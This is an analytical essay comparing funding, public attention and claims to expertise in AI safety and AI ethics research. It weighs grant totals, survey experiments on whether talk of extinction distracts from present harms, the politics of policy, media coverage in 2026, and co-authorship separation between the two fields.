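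Both totals are rough, partly because they count some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, another funder on the list. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor were a repeat, the 2026 total would fall by only $68 million, or less than 4%. Coefficient and Longview, which advises wealthy donors, may overlap more. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than the couple's own foundation, and some of those donors may also take advice from Longview.

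Some of the sums cover more than AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its giving, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess at the size of a programme called AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's impact on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Part of that sum arguably counts as funding for AI ethics, since harm to young people is a present harm. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

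Commitments also exceed spending when a funder is growing fast. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because it covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Many of the new grants last several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Researchers will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026.

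### How the ratio changes with what is counted

Humanity AI, the coalition that funds several critics' institutes, has pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The safety funders' 2026 total is nearly 19 times that average. Their 2025 total was less than 6 times the average, so the ratio roughly tripled in a year.

The $100 million figure for AI ethics may be too high or too low. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) explains that each member has to make grants in only one of the coalition's five areas, so a foundation could meet its obligation with grants to protect artists from AI and never fund a study of bias. Members also count grants from their existing portfolios, some of which they might have made anyway. On the other hand, the figure leaves out university salaries, government grants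 and foundations outside the coalition.

The table shows some defensible ways of counting.

| Safety funders, 2026 | Funders concerned with present effects, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's whole list: $1.85 billion | Humanity AI: $100 million | 19 to 1 |
| The list without the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and $68 million of possible repeats: $1.43 billion | Humanity AI: $100 million | 14 to 1 |
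| Manifund's whole list: $1.85 billion | Humanity AI without education, the arts and labour, if all five areas get equal shares: $40 million | 46 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving alone: $1 billion | Humanity AI and two other programmes for public benefit: $217 million | 5 to 1 |

The two other programmes are a $50 million OpenAI Foundation fund for community organisations and a plan by the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers. Neither pays for much AI ethics research, so the 5 to 1 ratio overstates funding for AI ethics. The 46 to 1 ratio understates it, because surveillance and working conditions are central subjects of AI ethics and some of the labour money will pay for work on them.

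Comparing institutes avoids some of these problems. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society together have about $12 million a year, judging by their recent grants and accounts. Redwood alone is due to get about three times that from Coefficient. By any of these counts, AI safety has several times as much money as AI ethics, but this doesn't show that one field took money from the other.

### Separate pots

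Two fields draw on separate money when the donors who fund one would never have funded the other. Most AI safety money seems to come from such donors. Coefficient's largest current call, Project Tailwind, offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, the call automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a proposal to audit welfare software would not reach a human reader.

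If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI catastrophe, most of the money they spend on it would probably go to malaria nets or farm animals. Roughly half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that it doesn't fund more work on American society because other funders already serve that area comparatively well. Those funders include Ford and MacArthur, so their support for AI ethics may even be a reason for Coefficient not to fund it.

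About two-thirds of the increase in AI safety funding between 2025 and 2026 comes from funders that were already giving to AI safety in 2025, so the growth does not seem to have come from donors who might otherwise have chosen AI ethics.

Lack of money doesn't hold back most of these funders either. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that one new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. A funder in this position already has unspent money, so rejecting a safety proposal doesn't free up money for another field.

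The two fields' funding overlaps slightly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up mainly to reduce existential risk, recommended about $8 million in 2026 through a track called Fairness. That is less than half a percent of the safety funders' total.

### Shared pots

The two fields compete for the same money when a funder has a fixed sum that it could spend on either. The clearest examples are government funds. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays universities about $1.5 million per project for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. The National Science Foundation also supports social science, so its officials could have spent their share on studies of automated welfare decisions. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs the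 Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million.

These programmes show that governments pay for safety research, but not that AI ethics lost money as a result. Evidence of that would be a budget that cut funding for fairness or accountability to pay for research on control. Even then, part of the British fund wouldn't count as money taken from ethics, because it comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists, whose contributions were probably never available for work on bias.

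The two fields probably compete for university posts too. A computer science department with one post in AI and society might hire a scholar of algorithmic bias or a scholar of AI control, and whoever it hires may stay for thirty years. A critic could lose more from that decision than from anything Coefficient does, although far less money is involved.

The largest pool of money open to both fields comes from donors who have just become rich or have not decided what to support. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company said little about which causes the fund would support, beyond excluding lobbying and political donations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, those shares are worth $75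 billion. An argument that catastrophe is a myth, or that it is imminent, could affect far more money in this fund than at a foundation that chose its causes ten years ago.

### Pots that grow together

Alarm about AI may also bring money to both fields. The best-known critics' institutes did not struggle after warnings of extinction reached the front pages in the spring of 2023, as they should have if the distraction claim were true of funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million for three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 for five years, so the annual rate nearly quadrupled. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year under the 2021 grant to $550,000 under the 2023 grant and more than $700,000 under the current one. Data & Society's revenue doubled between the year to May 2022, which was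 unusually bad, and the year to May 2025.

Ford, MacArthur and eight other foundations made their first joint pledge on 1 November 2023, the day a British summit on the dangers of advanced AI opened. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the launch statement for Humanity AI two years later, mentions fears about national security and physical safety as well as jobs and art. Public anxiety about AI in general, including talk of extinction, seems to have helped critics raise money.

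Critics' grants might still have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, because ChatGPT had made foundations eager to fund work on AI. Ford and MacArthur are also the donors least likely to be distracted, because they chose to focus on inequality and rights long ago. But the figures do rule out the simplest version of the distraction claim, that funding for critics' institutes fell once extinction was in the news.

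A fall in funding now would be harder to interpret. AI for Non Profits Network's *Weekly Briefing 05/26* (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of nonprofit chief executives say foundation grants have become harder to get since January 2025. An institute that loses a grant in 2026 may therefore have lost it because grants are harder for nonprofits in general to get, rather than because the money went to the other field.

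### What dismissal could earn

Where the two fields have separate funders, a critic can't expect much money from dismissing catastrophic risk. Calling superintelligence a fantasy will not persuade Coefficient to fund a study of warehouse work. The dismissal may please the critic's own funders, such as Ford and MacArthur, but they would probably fund the same study without it.

Dismissing existential risk can benefit a scholar when the two fields share a source of funding, though seldom very directly. Suppose a critic's essay persuades a government to move $10 million from AI control to fairness, and a hundred research groups have an equal chance of getting it. The critic's own group can expect $100,000 on average, and would probably have done better to spend the time on a grant application. The incentive to say that the rival subject is not real science is much stronger when a scholar sits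 on a small committee choosing between two proposals or two candidates, one of them from the scholar's own circle.

When the two fields compete for the same money, the capability claim is the most useful of the critics' claims, because if AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the rival project has nothing to prevent. It is also the riskiest, since a technical reviewer on the committee may know that it is wrong. The priority claim is safer, but it still allows the rival to argue for funding. A safety researcher on the same committee has a similar incentive to call work on bias trivial. What either of them says to a science ministry, a hiring committee or an undecided billionaire therefore deserves more scrutiny than what they say to funders who have already chosen a side.

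### Giving from AI company wealth

The undecided billionaires may soon have a great deal to give. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made a much-quoted estimate in May. She added up three sources:

- the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion
- the 80% of their wealth that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away, about $90 billion
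- money that Anthropic's employees will probably give, about $60 billion

If donors spend 10% of this $370 billion each year, that comes to $37 billion. TNW points out that Berger's September forecast of roughly $40 billion a year is essentially the same calculation. Ransohoff thinks the figure could approach $100 billion if the companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year.

Her estimate for the founders has held up fairly well. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the November listing price. But the 10% looks optimistic. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least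 $1 billion this year, less than half a percent of its stake, and its legal form exempts it from the minimum payout required of most large foundations. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

AI safety starts with an advantage in competing for this money because many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most measurable good. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) names AI safety and global health among the movement's favourite causes. But even one percent of the $37 billion would be $370 million a year, nearly four times Humanity AI's average.

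Some of the wealth already goes to other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in grants for 163 American nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use any particular AI product.

Many critics regard money of this kind as tainted, for specific reasons beyond dislike of its source. J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, who study technology's effects on people at Cornell and the University of California, Riverside, criticised a $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI and mental health. Its grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argue that studies this small will be inconclusive, that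 OpenAI is withholding the usage records researchers need most, and that the company gets credit for supporting science anyway. They have also found that bereaved families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money, so a $5,000 grant could do more harm than good to a scholar who needs those interviews.

Matias and Epps study the subject the programme was meant to fund, so they may have hurt their own chances of a grant by attacking it in public. That makes their criticism somewhat more credible than the same criticism from someone who had no chance of a grant.

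The OpenAI Foundation's structure worries other nonprofits. In January 2026, all but one of its board members also sat on OpenAI's board. During a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring for internal messages about their organising and funding. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Some safety funders share this concern. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in to keep its policy grants independent of their profits.

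Critics who argue that AI companies are selling an illusion face an awkward conflict when their grants are funded by shares in those companies. If investors came to agree with them, the shares would fall and the grants might disappear. Safety auditors have a similar problem, as TNW observes, because a crash would shrink their budgets just when struggling companies might be tempted to cut corners.

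A grant does not always stop the recipient from criticizing the funder. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation while it was a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, and its director said it would stay active in the coalition. PICO also planned to keep pressing the foundation to give away more money, which is probably the easiest criticism for a grantee to make.

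## Testing whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Foundations can increase their budgets when the public worries about AI, but ministers' time and front-page space are fixed. Talk of catastrophe may therefore take attention from present harms, even though critics' grants grew while extinction was in the news. Researchers have looked for signs of this in survey answers, internet searches, social media followings and laws.

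### Why attention might be scarce and why worry might spread

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, is the classic account of how problems compete for attention. A society contains far more harmful conditions than people can discuss. They discuss them in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations, and each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. Individuals also have limited time and sympathy. When an arena is full, one problem gains attention by displacing another. Dramatic and novel problems tend to win attention, as do those that suit powerful groups.

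If this model is right, critics have good reason to worry, because extinction is about as dramatic as a problem can be, while biased welfare software is a familiar problem whose victims have little power.

Hilgartner and Bosk described how rival definitions of a problem compete with one another, while the problem as a whole competes with unrelated ones. AI ethics and AI safety compete over what is wrong with AI, but they share an interest in drawing attention to AI over other problems. If a scare about extinction pushes fuel prices off the front page, both fields may get more coverage.

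Worry can also spread from one danger to another. Someone who reads that engineers can't control a chatbot may become more willing to believe that a hiring program is unfair. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues that a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make people less afraid of its other dangers. That is plausible for someone reading the news, but less so for a committee clerk who has only one free afternoon to schedule and must choose between topics.

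### Three experiments on 10,800 people

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments in 2024, recruiting different participants for each through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online research. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

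Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

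Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked about capability, or how likely AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third measured capability, likelihood and impact.

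If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
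| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some results would fall below 0.05 by chance.

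The headlines raised fear of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Fear of immediate harms rose in six of the seven comparisons and fell in one, though only one of the rises is statistically convincing.

A critic would predict the fall of 0.42, since a biased loan decision may look small beside the end of the world. The fall only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the June experiment, which the researchers ran partly to check the earlier results, found a slight rise. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The two experiments differed in ways that might matter. Half the May participants were British, and each rated one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. The simple average is a fall of about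 0.15 on a ten-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took "existential" literally, and it suggests that the impact scale captures large differences in severity poorly, since someone who rates job losses at eight can rate the death of everyone only two points higher.

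The experiments also did not make attention scarce. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate both present and long-term dangers highly, whereas an editor with one slot has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and gave some a petition to sign, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for months of news. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* calls the finding "rather definitive", which is too strong. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

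The two researchers had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. They call it largely speculative in their article, and Hoes announced the result with a jibe about "sci-fi doom".

Other survey work suggests that extinction competes less strongly for public concern than its severity might suggest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising people in every demographic group, and those about threats to jobs and children were the most effective. The study also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

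Trippenbach, who works for the Seismic Foundation, and the other authors take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They advise people who share their fear to campaign on jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. Safety campaigners who follow this advice will publicise harms that AI ethics scholars study.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the distraction claim as philosophers do, by writing it out as premises. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

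- it increases hype and investment
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrate on laws about future AI

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. They therefore have a stake in the answer, but readers can still check their reasons.

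Their case is strongest on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Their case is weaker on what companies choose to discuss. As evidence that companies care about present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable". Pichai was responding to a scandal, so his statement is weak evidence of what executives prefer to discuss unprompted.

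They point to lawmaking in California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also argue that industry leaders dominate policy debates in many fields, including tobacco and energy, where those leaders usually play down risks. Events have since made that effect look more real. 澎湃新闻 noted that the voluntary standards of September 2026 followed weeks in which executives of the same companies had warned that their products might be destructive. That sequence is close to what the critics had described, though the executives would probably have had influence with the president anyway.

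Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs exist. An engineer worried about bias might clean a model's training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that a waste of effort. They conclude only that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

Those who argue that attention to present harms held up rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. Grunewald looked at what happened after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their institutes held steady or rose.

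He also estimated how searches for different subjects moved together. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, searches for Emily Bender tended to rise by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright tended to fall by 0.3, and searches for most other subjects barely changed. On Twitter, critics gained followers faster during and after the alarm, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan.

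Grunewald called each piece of this evidence weak, since ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI at the time. The figures stop in 2023, and they measure interest in the critics more than interest in the harms those critics study. Someone might follow Bender because they enjoy arguments about superintelligence, without ever reading about welfare software.

### Who is invited, hired and heard

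The critics' best reply to the experiments is that their complaint is about institutions. A minister can still care about bias but spend the afternoon meeting with Sam Altman. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how talk of catastrophe affects institutional agendas, funding and decisions about who counts as an expert.

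The critics were concerned about institutions from the beginning. *Nature* complained in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. By November of that year, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the question of extinction had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics about catastrophic risk, has considered this reply and rejected it. When Hoes and Gilardi published their paper, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In comments that *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces, he distinguishes the opinions of individuals from the success of the coalitions that lobby on policy, and says the fear has not come true for either. He thinks the two coalitions have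 often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they are unwilling to work together. Because Narayanan gave up a claim that helped his own side, his testimony deserves more weight than the same conclusion from a safety researcher. It is still one person's reading of events, which particular cases can support or undermine.

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. More than a hundred unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity and objecting that the organisers had marginalised the people AI affects most. The government's list of participants did include some critics, among them the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace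 Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

The organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this and compare the summit to climate conferences, which also put global warming ahead of local air pollution. This defence is reasonable if work on present harms continues elsewhere, as it did at first. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a London speech that a faulty algorithm can be an existential threat to the person who loses health care because of it, and ten foundations announced their joint pledge for AI in the public interest. A few months later, a House of Lords committee repeated the critics' complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must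 not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

The summit's longest-lasting result, the AI Safety Institute that Britain set up to test advanced models, supports the critics better than the summit's agenda does. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Bletchley produced no comparable institute to study bias. There might have been none without Bletchley either, because alarm about catastrophe persuaded the government to spend the money.

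In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding a network of AI policy staff in Washington. It paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Congress's attention to speculative dangers. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

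This case fits the institutional complaint well. Few congressional offices have anyone who understands AI, so whoever drafts the briefing affects what a senator asks about. The donor could gain influence just by choosing the fellows. But a fellow on an outside salary adds to the staff without replacing the aide who works on privacy. Showing crowding out would require finding offices that did less on bias or privacy after a fellow arrived. Politico established who paid and where the fellows worked, but that does not show that other work shrank. Congress passed no law in 2023 or 2024 to control the most capable models, so any attention the fellows won for catastrophic risk produced little legislation.

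Congress's main AI law of 2025, the Take It Down Act, addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. That autumn, California adopted a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and, two weeks later, another on companion chatbots. The legislature had passed both in the same session.

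Opposition to regulation explains the setbacks to measures against biased algorithms better than talk of catastrophe does. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination in August 2025 after businesses lobbied against it, and in December Trump issued an order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's. The opponents of these measures wanted less regulation and did not ask legislators to work on extinction risk instead.

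*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* reverses the distraction claim, arguing that AI ethics has hurt the case for preventing catastrophe because its unpopularity with the Trump administration made the word "safety" toxic. This argument rests on impressions of Washington, and nobody has tested it with data either.

The alarm of September 2026 came too late in the year to test much, because most state legislatures, including California's, had already finished their sessions. The clearest sign of crowding out would be a committee dropping a scheduled bill on bias or surveillance to make room for one on superintelligence. The 2027 sessions will be the first good opportunity to look for this.

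### How alarm creates demand for critics

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company of racing to build superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory, according to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day Coxon was on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

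The first days of coverage support the complaint about who gets heard. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts within 72 hours, all of them AI industry researchers and executives. Zeteo mocked several of them for speaking up so late and credited outside critics with raising the alarm long before, but still gave the space to the insiders. Ball wrote in October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that journalists had done dismayingly little to examine where the claims came from and had assumed the people who build a technology must know best. He quoted Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

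But the alarm itself prompted Ball's article. Editors who have watched competitors run stories on extinction for a month have good reason to print a dissent. Gary Marcus addressed his reply to CNN's presenter by name. Gil Duran opened his November podcast with Gebru by describing billionaires who claim to be building a godlike machine, then asked whether the story was a marketing scheme. That was almost two months after Coxon resigned, so the demand for dissent outlasted the initial news coverage.

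Gebru was already in demand before Coxon resigned, so her earlier interviews provide a rough baseline. In June, Satyanarayana interviewed her for Scientific American about the state of American science (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), and Gebru said research funding should not come from corporations or the military. On 13 August she appeared in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). After the alarm she gave at least three more interviews, on 1 October, 10 October and 5 November. That is some increase, but the numbers are small, and she had another reason to be in the news.

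On 30 September, 22 days after Coxon's posts, the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of its four laureates for 2026. ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the foundation chose from 200 nominations from 72 countries, and a process of that size almost certainly began well before September. The alarm may have brought the prize more coverage without influencing the choice.

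The award citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) praises Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology rooted in justice. She did not win for denying that AI could kill everyone, and a scholar who expected extinction and blamed the companies for it could equally be praised for challenging concentrated power. The award is evidence that opposing powerful technology companies can bring public honour, but not of why Gebru holds her views.

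Two Democracy Now! interviews with the same guest, seven weeks apart, suggest that alarm about catastrophe may have changed what critics discussed on air. The programme's summary of the August interview gives the subject as how AI entrenches bias and inequality. Its summary of the October interview, broadcast the day after the award, is mainly about superintelligence, regulatory capture and whether claims of existential risk are overblown. The programme still interviewed her, but the conversation moved to a subject her opponents had raised. If this happened widely, present harms lost airtime even as critics gained it, and neither the Zurich experiments nor a count of followers would detect the loss. One programme can't establish a pattern, but a researcher could check for one in an archive of transcripts.

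Critics can therefore compete with talk of extinction for attention and also depend on it. Suppose news outlets run 100 items on the dangers of AI in an ordinary week, and critics appear in 30 of them. A scare raises the total to 500, and critics appear in 60. Their share has dropped from 30% to 12%, so they can truthfully say that talk of extinction is drowning them out, even though they appear twice as often as before. Hilgartner and Bosk noticed something similar among environmental campaigners and the industries they fought, who created work for each other and together kept the environment in the news.

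A producer who has just interviewed Hinton wants contrast from the next guest, and "it's a marketing story" provides more of it than "the risk may be real, but welfare software is more urgent." The alarm therefore brings more attention to critics who make the hype and capability claims than to those who make the priority claim, and more to those who state any of these claims bluntly. Some scholars may sharpen what they say in response, but producers can get the same result by calling people who were already blunt. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing what the same critics said about catastrophe before and after 8 September, including critics whom nobody invited.

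## Assessing what a discipline stands to gain or lose

Even a scholar who never appears on television and has no grant at risk has a stake in which question about AI people treat as central. Suppose a government appoints ten advisers on AI. If it mainly fears losing control of the technology, it will look for machine-learning engineers, security specialists and philosophers who study extreme risks. If it worries more about what AI is doing to people now, it will want lawyers, sociologists, linguists and scholars of science and technology studies. The group it passes over loses influence, and in time so do that group's students, journals and departments.

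Linguists have a particular interest in whether language models understand anything, because meaning is their subject. If officials decide that what a model can do matters more than what it understands, they will turn to the people who build and test models.

### Who counts as an expert

AI ethics scholars earn standing largely by getting papers past reviewers at conferences such as FAccT and AIES. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The newest safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts, so a safety researcher's reputation depends more on colleagues, employers and funders.

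An AI ethics scholar who trusts only peer-reviewed work is applying an ordinary academic standard, but that standard also excludes much of what AI safety researchers produce. A safety researcher can reasonably argue that peer review is too slow for a technology that changes every month, but this argument also favours the researcher's own colleagues. Because each field mostly judges its own work, few people in either have to persuade a reviewer from the other.

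Independence from technology companies can also raise a scholar's standing. New York Magazine's 2023 profile of Bender, *You Are Not a Parrot. And a chatbot is not a human*, observed that these companies employ or finance a large share of the academics who understand how to build language models. Experts without such ties are therefore rare, which makes them valuable, especially to journalists.

Sociologists use the term "boundary work", coined by Thomas Gieryn in 1983, for efforts to settle who is a real expert and which questions are serious. One of Gieryn's examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed the practical, factual side of science when competing with clergymen for authority and its pure, theoretical side when competing with engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall used whichever suited the occasion.

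Bender and Hanna provided a recent example from the ethics side. The description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticizes leading Democrats for getting closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The word "grifters" implies that these people are dishonest, and the inner quotation marks imply that their subject isn't safety. Listeners who accept this don't need to hear any argument about what AI can do.

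Bristow and colleagues report that some people on the safety side have dismissed AI ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar habit of treating ethics work as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Someone who talks this way implies that the serious problem is technical and that people without technical training aren't working on it.

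Boundary work gives scholars a way to reject a claim without examining it. The practice isn't necessarily dishonest, because every field has to exclude somebody. Without boundaries, for example, astronomers would have to review work on astrology.

### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences had published since 2020 and searched them for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from each list, then scored each author based on their papers.

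Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, limited to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. They also looked at chains of co-authors, which can connect two people who have never worked together. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors without changing the network.

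| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one field | 83.1% | Roughly 50% if people chose co-authors regardless of field |
| Shortest chains between the fields that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% with shuffled labels |
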